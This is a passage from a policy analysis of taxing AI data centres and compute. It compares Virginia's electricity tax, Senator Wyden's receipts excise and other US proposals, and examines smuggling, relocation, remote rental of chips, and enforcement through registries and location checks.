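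This may be optimistic for the first year. News From The States reports that JLARC put the industry's power use at about 5,050 megawatts in 2024. If that was the peak and average use was 90% of it, the tax would have raised about $440 million that year. To reach the cap, data centres would have to use about 37% more electricity than in 2024. They have grown since then, and the utility Dominion had requests for 70,000 megawatts from large customers at the end of 2025, though many of those projects will never be built.

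Above the cap, growth in electricity use lowers the effective rate. If data centres used 80 billion kilowatt-hours, they would pay $880 million and get about $280 million back, for an effective rate of 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. The state would collect no more revenue from additional data centres, even if they strained the grid.

TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* describes the tax as a charge for the harm that data centres do to third parties. The charge is crude because an operator pays the same rate at three in the morning as during a heatwave, when the grid has the least spare capacity, and because the money goes to the state's general fund rather than to households whose bills have risen.

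### The exemption Virginia kept

Virginia also exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on their equipment, and the same budget kept that exemption until 2035. The state's tax department estimates the exemption saved data centres $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*. That is about three times the maximum the electricity tax can raise in a year.

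The difference is also large for a single chip. At an assumed sales-tax rate of 6%, the exemption saves the buyer of a $40,000 chip $2,400 at purchase. The chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment use about 24,500 kilowatt-hours a year, on which the new tax is $270. By the time the tax expires, the buyer will have paid $540. Even if Virginia renewed the tax for the whole five years, the total would be about $1,350, and the buyer could then replace the chip and claim the exemption again.

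Virginia's Senate had voted to end the exemption early, but according to TaxProf Blog, the final deal was essentially what data-centre lobbyists had asked for. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, still advises operators to prepare for further changes.

Virginia lost less than the $1.9 billion that data centres saved, because some of them would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. If a quarter of the equipment would have gone to other states, Virginia gave up about $1.4 billion. If three-quarters would have, it gave up less than $500 million and gained property taxes from data centres it would not otherwise have had.

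JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, lists the tax incentive as one of several reasons for the region's lead in data centres, along with its fibre network, cheap and reliable energy, available land and nearby customers. It is harder to tell how much each reason contributed. An operator that wants to be close to Washington might have chosen Virginia even if it had to pay the sales tax, while one that could work equally well from Ohio might not have.

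Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the most obvious place to start is "nixing all the subsidies", and he predicts that companies would build anyway. His prediction is more convincing for the country than for one state. An exemption in Virginia can attract a data centre from Maryland without adding to the national total, so states have good reason to give up their exemptions together but little reason to go first.

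### Senator Wyden's plan

The most detailed federal proposal is the white paper that Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released in August 2026. It would end tax breaks for new data centres and charge an excise on data centres' gross receipts (their revenue before costs).

New data centres would lose three tax breaks. They could no longer deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Opportunity Zone funds, which get tax relief for investing in poor areas, could no longer invest in new data centres. Rent from new data centres would no longer qualify for the favourable tax treatment of real estate investment trusts, property companies that pay little corporate tax if they distribute their profits.

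The excise would apply to data centres in the United States at a "low single-digit rate". The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff define a data centre broadly, as a place that mainly holds equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. Internet infrastructure would be exempt, as would a small computer department that a company owns and runs for its own staff, provided the company doesn't sell AI or cloud services. A small local operator would also be exempt unless it sold to a hyperscaler.

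The operator would owe the tax, generally the company that runs and maintains the data centre and can sell its services, whether or not it owns the building. If an investment fund owns a data centre and a cloud company runs it and rents out the computing, the cloud company would pay. The rule is less clear when a landlord maintains the power and cooling while its tenants run the servers and sell the computing. Virginia avoids that question by taxing whoever pays for the electricity.

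The largest operators would not get the relief for equipment from before 2024. For other operators, the relief would be based on the equipment's original cost rather than its current value, which is generous to those whose old servers are almost entirely written off. The relief would shrink automatically as they replaced those servers.

The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) announced draft legislation on 23 October that would introduce an excise and remove research tax credits for data centres. Wyden wants the excise to fund help for workers. He released the draft alongside a separate bill that would expand unemployment insurance and pay displaced workers while they retrain. The tax package is still a discussion draft, and the announcement doesn't give a rate for the excise.

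### Receipts that nobody received

A hyperscaler earns no taxable receipts from computing it does for itself. It could also rent computing cheaply to an AI company it partly owns and make its profit elsewhere.

The white paper proposes assuming a minimum level of receipts for each operator. Officials would calculate this minimum by adding part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's spending on items such as electricity and wages, and a profit markup typical of technology companies. The operator would pay tax on this figure or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

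Suppose a hyperscaler builds a data centre for $1 billion. All the figures in this table, including the equipment's five-year life and the 25% markup, are assumptions because the white paper doesn't specify them.

| Part of the calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| One-fifth of the $800 million spent on chips and other equipment | $160 million |
| One-fortieth of the $200 million spent on the building | $5 million |
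| Electricity | $25 million |
| Wages and maintenance | $10 million |
| Total cost | $200 million |
| Markup of 25% | $50 million |
| Deemed minimum receipts | $250 million |

At an assumed rate of 3%, the hyperscaler would owe at least $7.5 million a year. The result depends on how it uses the computing.

| Use of the data centre | Actual receipts | Taxed receipts | Tax at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
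| Runs only the company's own AI service | Nothing | $250 million | $7.5 million |
| Rents everything to an AI company it partly owns, at a discount | $180 million | $250 million | $7.5 million |
| Rents everything to unrelated customers | $300 million | $300 million | $9 million |

Companies would argue most about how long chips last. If officials assumed three years instead of five, the yearly equipment cost would rise to $267 million and the minimum tax to $11.5 million. Assuming six years would lower the minimum tax to $6.5 million. Cutting the markup from 25% to 15% would reduce the tax by only $0.6 million.

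Most of the deemed receipts come from the cost of chips and servers, so for a hyperscaler that uses its own data centre, the excise would work much like an annual tax on hardware. A $40,000 chip would add $8,000 a year to costs and $10,000 to deemed receipts, on which the tax would be $300. Over five years, the tax would total $1,500, or 3.75% of the chip's price. The excise could therefore serve as a modest compute tax without counting FLOPs or tokens.

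The minimum would apply to two groups of data centres. The first group is those that a "massive" operator owns, leases or runs. The white paper suggests counting any business whose data-centre assets originally cost more than $25 billion, the cost of 25 data centres like the one in the example. The second group is those that sell more than half their services to a single "major payor", which the white paper suggests could be any company that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. An independent operator with one building could therefore be covered if an AI company that size bought more than half of its services.

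The second group matters because large AI companies often rent. A hyperscaler can also promise to lease every server in a data centre before it is built, and so get nearly all the benefits of ownership. The rules would cover guarantees and financing deals that give the largest companies this kind of control. But the minimum would rarely affect an independent operator that charges a normal price, because its receipts would usually exceed the minimum already.

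Receipts can also fall below the minimum for innocent reasons. Suppose the example data centre is new and rents out only half its capacity in the first year, for $150 million. It pays $7.5 million, although 3% of its actual receipts is only $4.5 million. The next year it is full and takes in $300 million. According to the white paper, a limited credit might let the operator deduct some of the extra $3 million from its second tax bill.

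The excise would also apply to services sold to American customers by data centres in space, which companies including SpaceX and Blue Origin have proposed. If the owner claimed that the data centre was a foreign asset, the customers would have to withhold tax from their payments. For data centres on the ground, the excise instead depends on their location. It would therefore apply if a French company rented computing in Virginia, but not if it rented the same computing in orbit. Wyden's staff have left open how to treat ordinary data centres abroad.

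### Could the tax take more than the whole profit?

Michel, a tax economist at the Cato Institute, argues that it could. The model data centre that would owe $6.6 million at a 3% rate has a 15% margin on its $220 million in revenue, or $33 million in profit before tax. As a share of profit, the excise is

$$\frac{\text{tax rate}}{\text{profit margin}} = \frac{3\%}{15\%} = 20\%.$$

Michel adds this to estimates by Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation of the taxes that data centres already pay in 12 places. The total would be 44% of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, where existing taxes take 24%, and 100% in Santa Clara County, California, where they take 80%. Most of the existing burden comes from property and electricity taxes, which a data centre owes whether or not it makes a profit.

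The arithmetic is correct, but it seems to leave out a deduction. American companies can normally deduct excise taxes from their taxable profit unless Congress forbids it. At the 21% federal rate, the deduction would save the data centre about $1.4 million and reduce the total in Santa Clara to about 96%.

The profit margin matters far more. Here is the burden of the 3% tax on its own, with revenue still at $220 million.

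| Profit margin | Profit before tax | Excise as a share of profit | After the federal deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11 million | 60% | 47% |
| 10% | $22 million | 30% | 24% |
| 15% | $33 million | 20% | 16% |
| 30% | $66 million | 10% | 8% |
| 50% | $110 million | 6% | 5% |

Michel calculates that at a 10% margin, total taxes would exceed the whole profit in four of the 12 places. In the Tax Foundation's own analysis, Lautz and colleagues make a similar point, saying that a 4% tax could take 40% or even 200% of a company's net income. By the same formula, those shares correspond to margins of 10% and 2%.

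Few people would build a data centre for margins like these. Michel's data centre cost $1 billion, so a profit of $33 million is a return of only 3.3%. Existing taxes in Santa Clara would leave its owners $6.6 million, a return of less than 1%, and Wyden's tax would take the rest of the profit from a project that had already failed as an investment. The return looks better if the owners borrow, because they then put in less of their own money. But if they wanted a profit of 8% on the full $1 billion before tax, with the same costs, they would need revenue of $267 million and a margin of 30%. The excise would then take 10% of the profit.

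Both analyses also keep the price of computing fixed. An operator could recover the whole 3% tax by raising its prices by about 3.1%. It might not manage that immediately, since it presumably already charges as much as customers will pay. But if the tax made new data centres less profitable, companies would build fewer of them until prices rose, so customers would probably pay much of the tax in the long run.

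A better objection is that the tax would fall hardest on the wrong companies. Wyden says hyperscalers would bear most of it. They would certainly pay most of it, but Michel points out that if they are the most profitable operators, the tax will take a smaller share of their profits than of their competitors'. The exemption for small local operators helps only those that don't sell to hyperscalers. A mid-sized cloud company that borrows heavily to build data centres for Microsoft would not be exempt, and would owe the tax even in a year when it lost money.

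### The supporters' case

Wyden's staff reply that demand is too strong for the tax to stop construction. That is plausible for a 3% tax, because AI chips' performance per dollar has recently improved fast enough to offset a 3.1% price rise in less than a month. The reply would be weaker if the rate were higher or if the tax led companies to build the same data centres abroad.

Michel and the Tax Foundation argue that existing taxes on profits and capital gains will capture AI's returns without a special levy. Supporters of a levy doubt this, and Ramzanali cites calculations by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning think tank, that put effective federal tax rates at 1.4% for Amazon, 2.4% for Microsoft, 3.6% for Meta and 7.9% for Alphabet, compared with the ordinary corporate rate of 21%.

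Profits taxed at these low rates may still be taxed later, because a company that deducts the full cost of its chips this year has nothing left to deduct for them next year. But while it keeps buying more chips every year, the new deductions can keep outweighing the missing ones and delay the tax. An excise would raise money during the boom, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to fund help for displaced workers now. The institute recommends broader changes than Wyden does. It wants to reform taxes on capital gains and corporate profits, and to change depreciation rules so that the tax code treats automation and labour roughly alike.

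The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supports Wyden's excise and also calls for one on energy. Wyden's excise would tax receipts, so a data centre that doubled its electricity use while its receipts stayed the same would pay no more unless the minimum applied. Under the minimum, it would pay more only because its electricity bill had risen.

The property industry objects to the word "incentives". Real Estate Roundtable's *Roundtable Weekly* describes Wyden's change as a discriminatory penalty because it would exclude data centres from rules that apply to many kinds of investment. That description fits the loss of the immediate deduction, which a company can also claim for a tractor or a printing press. It fits Opportunity Zones less well, because they exist to attract investment to poor areas. A finished data centre employs few people, and Wyden's staff argue that it brings those areas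 little lasting benefit.

### Ending the immediate write-off

A U.S. Senate bill by Mark Warner of Virginia, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, dated 21 July, would take away only the immediate deduction, known as full expensing or 100% bonus depreciation. It would also make data centres report how much electricity and water they use.

Full expensing is valuable because money now is worth more than money later. A profitable company that buys a $40,000 chip can deduct all of it at once and save $8,400 in tax at the 21% rate. If it instead had to make five equal deductions, one now and one in each of the next four years, it would still save $8,400 in total, but at 8% interest those savings would be worth only about $7,240 today. Spreading out the deductions would therefore cost the company about $1,160, or 2.9% of the chip's price.

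A company with no taxable profit would lose much less, because it owes no tax this year that could be reduced. Warner's bill would therefore put most of its burden on profitable hyperscalers, while a tax on receipts also charges companies that lose money. This makes Warner's bill a better fit for Wyden's stated aim of charging those most able to pay.

The Tax Foundation estimates that Warner's bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. Lautz and colleagues did not model Wyden's excise tax, which has no fixed rate.

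### Taxes on power and emissions

Representative Andrea Salinas's bill in the U.S. House resembles Virginia's law but sets the rate at one cent per kilowatt-hour. The money could go towards affordable housing, public lands, infrastructure and hazardous waste clean-up. If Virginia kept its own tax, a data centre there would pay 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in total, and the 100-megawatt example would owe about $16.6 million a year instead of $8.7 million.

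Senator Elizabeth Warren outlined an excise tax on data centres' energy use in a Time article in May 2026, along with a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax. According to NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*, her plan would also charge AI companies themselves, but it has few specifics. Some critics worry that the plan would discourage investment in the electricity grid, though that depends on how the revenue is spent, since a government could put some of it into power lines. NOTUS also reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wants to end data centres' tax breaks and address the cost of the grid upgrades they require.

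The Clean Cloud Act, an older bill that Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman proposed in April 2025, would put a carbon fee on the electricity that data centres and cryptocurrency miners use (Axios, *Whitehouse sets a marker on data center power spike*, 2025). Such a fee reflects the damage from emissions better than a flat rate per kilowatt-hour, but it does less to discourage data centres from taking clean power that other customers wanted.

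One argument for these taxes is that data centres raise other people's electricity bills. Seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised in March 2026 to absorb the utility costs of their AI data centres, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). If they keep that promise, a tax to recover the same costs would charge them twice, but the promise does not cover emissions or lost jobs.

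### AI compute or every data centre?

Most of these measures would tax data centres in general. Only Warner's has a test for AI.

| Measure | Status | What it would cost a data centre | Must it run AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's electricity tax | In force until July 2028 | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | No |
| Wyden's package | Discussion draft | A small percentage of receipts, and the loss of several tax breaks | No |
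| Warner's bill | Introduced | The loss of immediate deductions | Yes, for at least 20% of its use |
| Salinas's bill | Introduced | One cent per kilowatt-hour | No |
| Clean Cloud Act | Proposed in 2025 | A fee on emissions from its electricity | No |
| Warren's excise | Outlined in an article | A tax on energy | Not specified |

Nextgov reported that Wyden's excise would apply to data centres that mainly handle AI, but the white paper contains no such condition, so a data centre that stores only email and bank records would owe it too. AI would still account for a large part of the tax, because AI chips are expensive and raise both the rent an operator can charge and the deemed minimum. The reduction for equipment from before 2024 would focus the tax further on AI, since most of the world's AI chips are newer. Age is a rough test, since a new server for online shopping would not get the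 reduction either, but an auditor can check it against an invoice.

Warner's 20% test is closer to a tax on AI and much harder to apply. Lautz and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't specify how to measure the 20%. If AI servers took up 10% of a data centre's floor space and used 40% of its electricity, the owner would keep its immediate deductions if the tax office measured space but lose them if it measured power. Keeping them would be worth about $23 million to a profitable owner with $800 million of equipment. The owner could also put its AI servers in one building and everything else in another, and lose the deductions only on the first.

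## Avoidance and enforcement: smuggling, relocation and remote use

A company that moves its AI servers into a separate building to keep a deduction is legally avoiding tax, while one that hides them from the tax office is committing the crime of tax evasion. Most of the evidence about AI chips concerns crime, because smugglers have been violating US export bans for years. But a compute tax would probably lose more revenue to legal avoidance, such as building or renting data centres abroad.

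### When evasion pays

Evading a tax pays when the tax saved is greater than the cost of hiding plus the expected penalty:

$$T > c + pF,$$

where $T$ is the tax, $c$ the cost of hiding, $p$ the chance of getting caught and $F$ the penalty, including any tax the company then has to pay. Suppose the tax on the imaginary $40,000 chip is $4,000, front companies and detours cost $2,000 per chip, and the authorities catch a quarter of evaders. To make evasion a losing bet, the penalty has to be more than $8,000 per chip.

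Evading a ban is worth much more than evading a tax. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would be a gain of $20,000 to $40,000 on the hypothetical chip. With the same costs and odds, the penalty would have to be at least $72,000 to deter smuggling. Under a tax, the gain can't be larger than the tax, because anyone can pay the tax and buy the chip legally.

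The number of chips smuggled past a ban is a poor guide to what would happen under a 10% tax, but a better guide to what would happen under a tax of 50% or 100%. Rates that high can be justified under the lost-customers model of automation. Evidence about how reliable inspections and records are applies at every tax rate, because a forged document is equally hard to spot whatever the motive.

Hiding chips from a tax would also carry different risks from smuggling them. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so buyers there have little to fear from American prosecutors. A company that hid chips from its own government could be taken to court at home, and it would lose an income-tax deduction. For a profitable company, that deduction is worth $8,400 on the imaginary chip, so hiding the chip to avoid a $4,000 tax would cost it money even if nobody found out. Companies that make losses, including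 some of the largest AI developers, would give up less.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and roughly 3% of the world's.

The estimate combines two methods. The first counts chips reported in indictments and press investigations to have left legitimate supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undiscovered cases, arriving at about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one probably handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives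 about 700,000.

Estimates of total smuggling depend most on the share that investigators detect, which is unknown. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If known cases account for 200,000 H100-equivalents that really reached China, the total would be 250,000 at 80% detection and 2 million at 10%. About nine-tenths of the compute in the diversion allegations comes from two cases, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not ruled on most of the diversion allegations.

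Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together. Epoch AI also took much of its model of Chinese sellers from the CNAS work, so the three estimates are not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

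Losing 3% of the world's compute to a rival may matter a great deal for national security, but it would be a small loss for a finance ministry. A worldwide tax that missed 3% of chips would still collect 97% of the revenue due.

A legal but taxed route can compete with smuggling. If an H200 is priced at $24,000 and Nvidia passes on the whole 25% tariff, a Chinese buyer pays $30,000. A smuggled one at 1.5 times the untaxed price would cost $36,000. According to Epoch AI, demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen when the United States lifted its ban on the weaker H20 in July 2025. It isn't clear whether the fall lasted, because China soon restricted H20 imports.

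### Prosecutions and testimony

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the US government charged a co-founder of Supermicro with masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI notes that the indictment traces only $510 million of servers to China, though prosecutors appear to believe at least half of the total went there. In a smaller case in Florida, prosecutors said a fake property company helped send 400 older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

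*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the allegation that the defendants in the Supermicro case showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. A tax inspector who only reads serial numbers off labels can miss this kind of fraud. Checking that the machines work is slower but much harder to fool.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers that contain Nvidia's chips. He had long maintained that Nvidia's advanced chips were not being diverted to China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls the statement his first public acknowledgement of the problem.

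Huang also said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Nvidia staff inspecting Megaspeed's data centres began to suspect that the company didn't want them to see some of the equipment (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR reports that Huang had known since 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

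According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China. But a tax office wouldn't need to prove where they went if the law made the importer liable for every chip until it documented a sale. At $4,000 per chip, the tax on those chips would be about $200 million.

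Nvidia was the company best placed to notice the gap, but it also earned money on every sale to Megaspeed. Huang says Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. A tax that relied on sellers to police their customers would create the same conflict of interest unless sellers owed the tax when their customers cheated.

### Moving the data centre

A data centre can't be moved once it is built, so a new tax mainly affects where companies build the next one. This gives tax revenue only limited protection, because at the recent rate of growth about two-thirds of the world's AI compute is less than a year old.

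Estimates of how much taxes influence location vary widely. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed studies of American state and local incentives in 2018 and concluded that a typical incentive changes between 2% and 25% of the decisions it rewards. JLARC, Virginia's audit commission, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data-centre investment that used the state's sales-tax exemption would not have come without it. Both estimates could be right, because a factory depends on local workers and suppliers, while a data centre can often do the same work in the next state. Neither figure applies directly to moves between countries, where power, law and security differ much more.

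Power is often worth more than the tax. Earlier arithmetic on the imaginary chip gives some idea of the exchange rate:

- To repay its cost, the chip has to earn about $10,000 a year after running costs. A company whose chips sit waiting for a grid connection loses as much in five months as it would pay under a $4,000 tax.
- Electricity that costs 3.3 cents more per kilowatt-hour cancels the same tax saving over five years.
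- Virginia's electricity tax costs about $270 a year, which is equivalent to a delay of ten days.

To attract developers, an untaxed site abroad has to be nearly as quick and cheap to power as the taxed one. In northern Virginia, where the utility Dominion has requests for far more power than it can soon supply, a modest tax might not reduce construction. If one developer left the queue to build in Ireland, another would probably take its place.

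Permit limits can push data centres abroad. In November 2026, voters in several US states approved measures to limit data-centre construction (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*). American companies are also building abroad even though they have no compute tax to escape. Amazon's cloud business plans to invest €18 billion in Germany next year, some of it in data centres, and Google has committed €13 billion to Finland. They have European customers, some of whom want their data kept nearby.

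Training is easier to move abroad than services that depend on local data, because a developer can train a model anywhere and copy it home. Models can also answer questions from abroad with little added delay. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and return, while a language model may take several seconds to write its answer. A high tax in one country would therefore probably move a lot of computing abroad in the long run, even if a low tax moved little.

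The US government has some control over relocation because it restricts where chips can go. A rule from BIS, the export-control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule exempts qualifying American-owned users in those countries if the exporter reports the shipment. An American hyperscaler could still build its next data centre in Malaysia to avoid a tax at home, but the government would have a record of the chips.

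### Renting chips abroad

A developer can avoid a domestic tax on deployed chips by renting chips abroad, without moving any hardware. Suppose an American company rents 10,000 chips for $15,000 each a year, and the United States starts charging $1,000 a year for every chip in its data centres. If the cloud provider passes on the full tax, the company can save $10 million a year by renting equivalent chips in Malaysia at the original price. Customs officers can't tax the switch because no goods cross the American border.

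Chinese companies got round the export bans by renting banned chips in other countries, which the rules generally allowed until November 2026. Deutscher cites press reports that they trained models in Malaysia. BIS's new rule requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that provides significant computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or certain other countries.

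A tax could use several ideas from the rule. The rule applies only above a total performance score of 12 million, about 760 H100s, so small customers are exempt. It counts linked data centres that share work together, which stops a customer from splitting a large job between several small sites. It also applies according to a customer's ultimate parent, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. It is too early to know how well the rule works, though Deutscher cites a report that at least two chipmakers paused some shipments in response.

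The usual tax remedy is withholding, in which the American company would deduct part of each payment to its Malaysian landlord and send it to the US Treasury. To match the domestic tax of $1,000 per chip, the withholding rate on rent of $15,000 per chip would have to be about 6.7%. A profitable company would have little reason to hide the payments, because it would then lose its tax deduction for the rent, which saves $3,150 per chip at the 21% corporate tax rate. Senator Wyden's plan uses withholding for data centres in space but leaves open how to treat those on the ground abroad.

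A withholding tax fails if no payment leaves the country. An American company's Malaysian subsidiary could rent the chips, train a model and send only the finished model home. To cover this case, the law would have to treat a subsidiary's purchases as the parent's, much as the BIS rule does. Tax treaties may also prevent a country from withholding income tax on a foreign company's business profits, so lawmakers would probably need to write the charge as an excise on the buyer.

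On 20 November 2026, President Trump said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate, start date or list of companies, and said he had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. He also said he would not allow a project in Finland. The day before he spoke, BIS's rule had taken effect with its exemption for American-owned users in Malaysia and the other four countries.

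Trump's tax would depend on who owns the data centre, while withholding depends on who pays for the computing.

| Use of a data centre in Finland | Withholding on US payments abroad | Tax on US companies' foreign data centres |
|---|---|---|
| An American start-up rents from a Finnish owner | Taxed | Not taxed |
| An American start-up rents from Google's Finnish subsidiary | Taxed | Taxed |
| Google runs its own AI service there | Not taxed, unless the law deems receipts | Taxed |
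| A German carmaker rents from Google | Not taxed | Taxed |

Withholding is the better way to protect a domestic compute tax because it leaves American companies free to compete for foreign customers. Trump's version, a tax on foreign data centres, would send the German carmaker's business to a European or Chinese provider, and American developers could rent from the same provider untaxed. With no domestic tax, it would encourage companies to build in the United States without making AI computing there more expensive. But if combined with an equal domestic tax, it would reach an unusually large share of the world's AI compute, since five American companies own 71% of it.

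The threat has no clear legal basis yet. A tariff wouldn't work, because chips can travel from Taiwan to Finland without entering the United States. Trump would presumably need Congress to pass a new tax, though he could obstruct some projects on his own by refusing export licences.

### Registries and records

Export enforcement often involves checking that declared chips are still where they should be, while domestic tax enforcement involves finding chips that nobody has declared. A registry that starts at the factory can help with both. Each chip would have a serial number and a registered owner, who would owe the tax until another owner took over the registration, as with a car.

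No such registry exists. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create one for exported chips, but think it may be impossible to get full cooperation from foreign governments and the many small resellers. A production tax would make a registry easier to build, because the factory's tax return would list every chip from the start.

The registry would let inspectors ask for chips at random. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving an owner 24 to 48 hours to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If a tenth of a company's registered chips were missing, asking for 30 at random would expose at least one missing chip with a probability of

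$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%.$$

Random returns of AI chips would cause little disruption, since operators in one study of 1,056 GPUs already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. Nobody appears to have tried such returns, and embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas.

Customs records already exist, and BIS has the authority to compare export filings with carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts, but it isn't clear how often it does. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these checks as low because smugglers can forge documents and set up front companies. The filings also show what a company has bought over the years, not what it has now. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from a special category of approved data centres.

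Utility data can reveal large undeclared sites. Ten thousand of the imaginary chips, with their cooling, draw about 28 megawatts, which a utility would notice. A site with a hundred chips draws 280 kilowatts and could pass for an ordinary business. Small evaders would be hard to find this way, but they would also owe little tax.

Staffing may be a bigger constraint than technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in 2027. That money also has to cover export controls on many other goods, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt it would be enough. They would like private auditors to share the work, though the government has no system for accrediting them. A tax could pay for its own inspectors, since $450 million is little more than 1% of what a 10% tax on Nvidia's chips might raise.

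### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would matter most for a tax that exempts exports or chips installed abroad. A company could claim that its chips were in Ireland while it used them in Ohio, so a tax office would want proof of their location.

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after $t$ milliseconds means that the chip is at most

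$$d = \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t$$

kilometres away. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 kilometres. Checks from several servers narrow the area, and a secret key inside the chip confirms which chip is answering.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. But the method can't track a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, and a determined operator might interfere with the network, the servers or the chip's key.

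Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a replacement for the key: a program that tells chips of the same model apart by tiny differences left by manufacturing. In a test on 24 H200s, it identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one measurement and every time from the better of two measurements. They have not shown that this works for thousands of chips, or after a chip has been moved or heated.

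Timing is also a problem. Each measurement takes about 2.9 seconds, much longer than the signal takes to travel. A variation of only 1%, or 29 milliseconds, would add 2,900 kilometres of uncertainty to the chip's location, more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. For now, the technique is better suited to confirming a chip's identity than its location.

Nvidia already sells chips that can use a location tool called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it. The tool covers over 100,000 GPUs so far, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia has not published results showing how well the tool withstands cheating.

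US law does not yet require location checks. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, could lead to them. Congress is considering including it in the annual defence bill, whose final text is due this month. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some form of security for exported chips, but would let it choose between location checks, inspections and other methods. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need only be "periodic", so a company could prepare for them.

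The chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers, which suggests that Foster was right about basic feasibility.

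Even if it passed, the bill would be of limited use to a tax office because it covers only exported chips, and roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A domestic tax on installed chips would need a separate law, and cloud companies might resist giving the government real-time data on where their hardware is.

### The main way round each levy

| Levy | Main form of avoidance | Most useful response |
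|---|---|---|
| Production tax | Buying from an untaxed foundry, or designing chips just below the threshold | The same tax in other chipmaking countries, and a tax that rises gradually |
| Export tax | False destinations and low declared values | Licence and customs records, with location checks after delivery |
| Import tariff | Leaving the chips abroad and renting them | Withholding on rent paid abroad |
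| Tax on installed chips or electricity | Building the next data centre in another country | A low rate, or a border adjustment agreed with other governments |
| Tax on cloud purchases or receipts | Using the company's own chips, or renting through a foreign subsidiary | Deemed receipts, and rules that look at the parent company |
| Tax on tokens | Running a free model on the company's own chips, or buying from a foreign provider that doesn't register | A registry of large GPU owners, and withholding by business customers |

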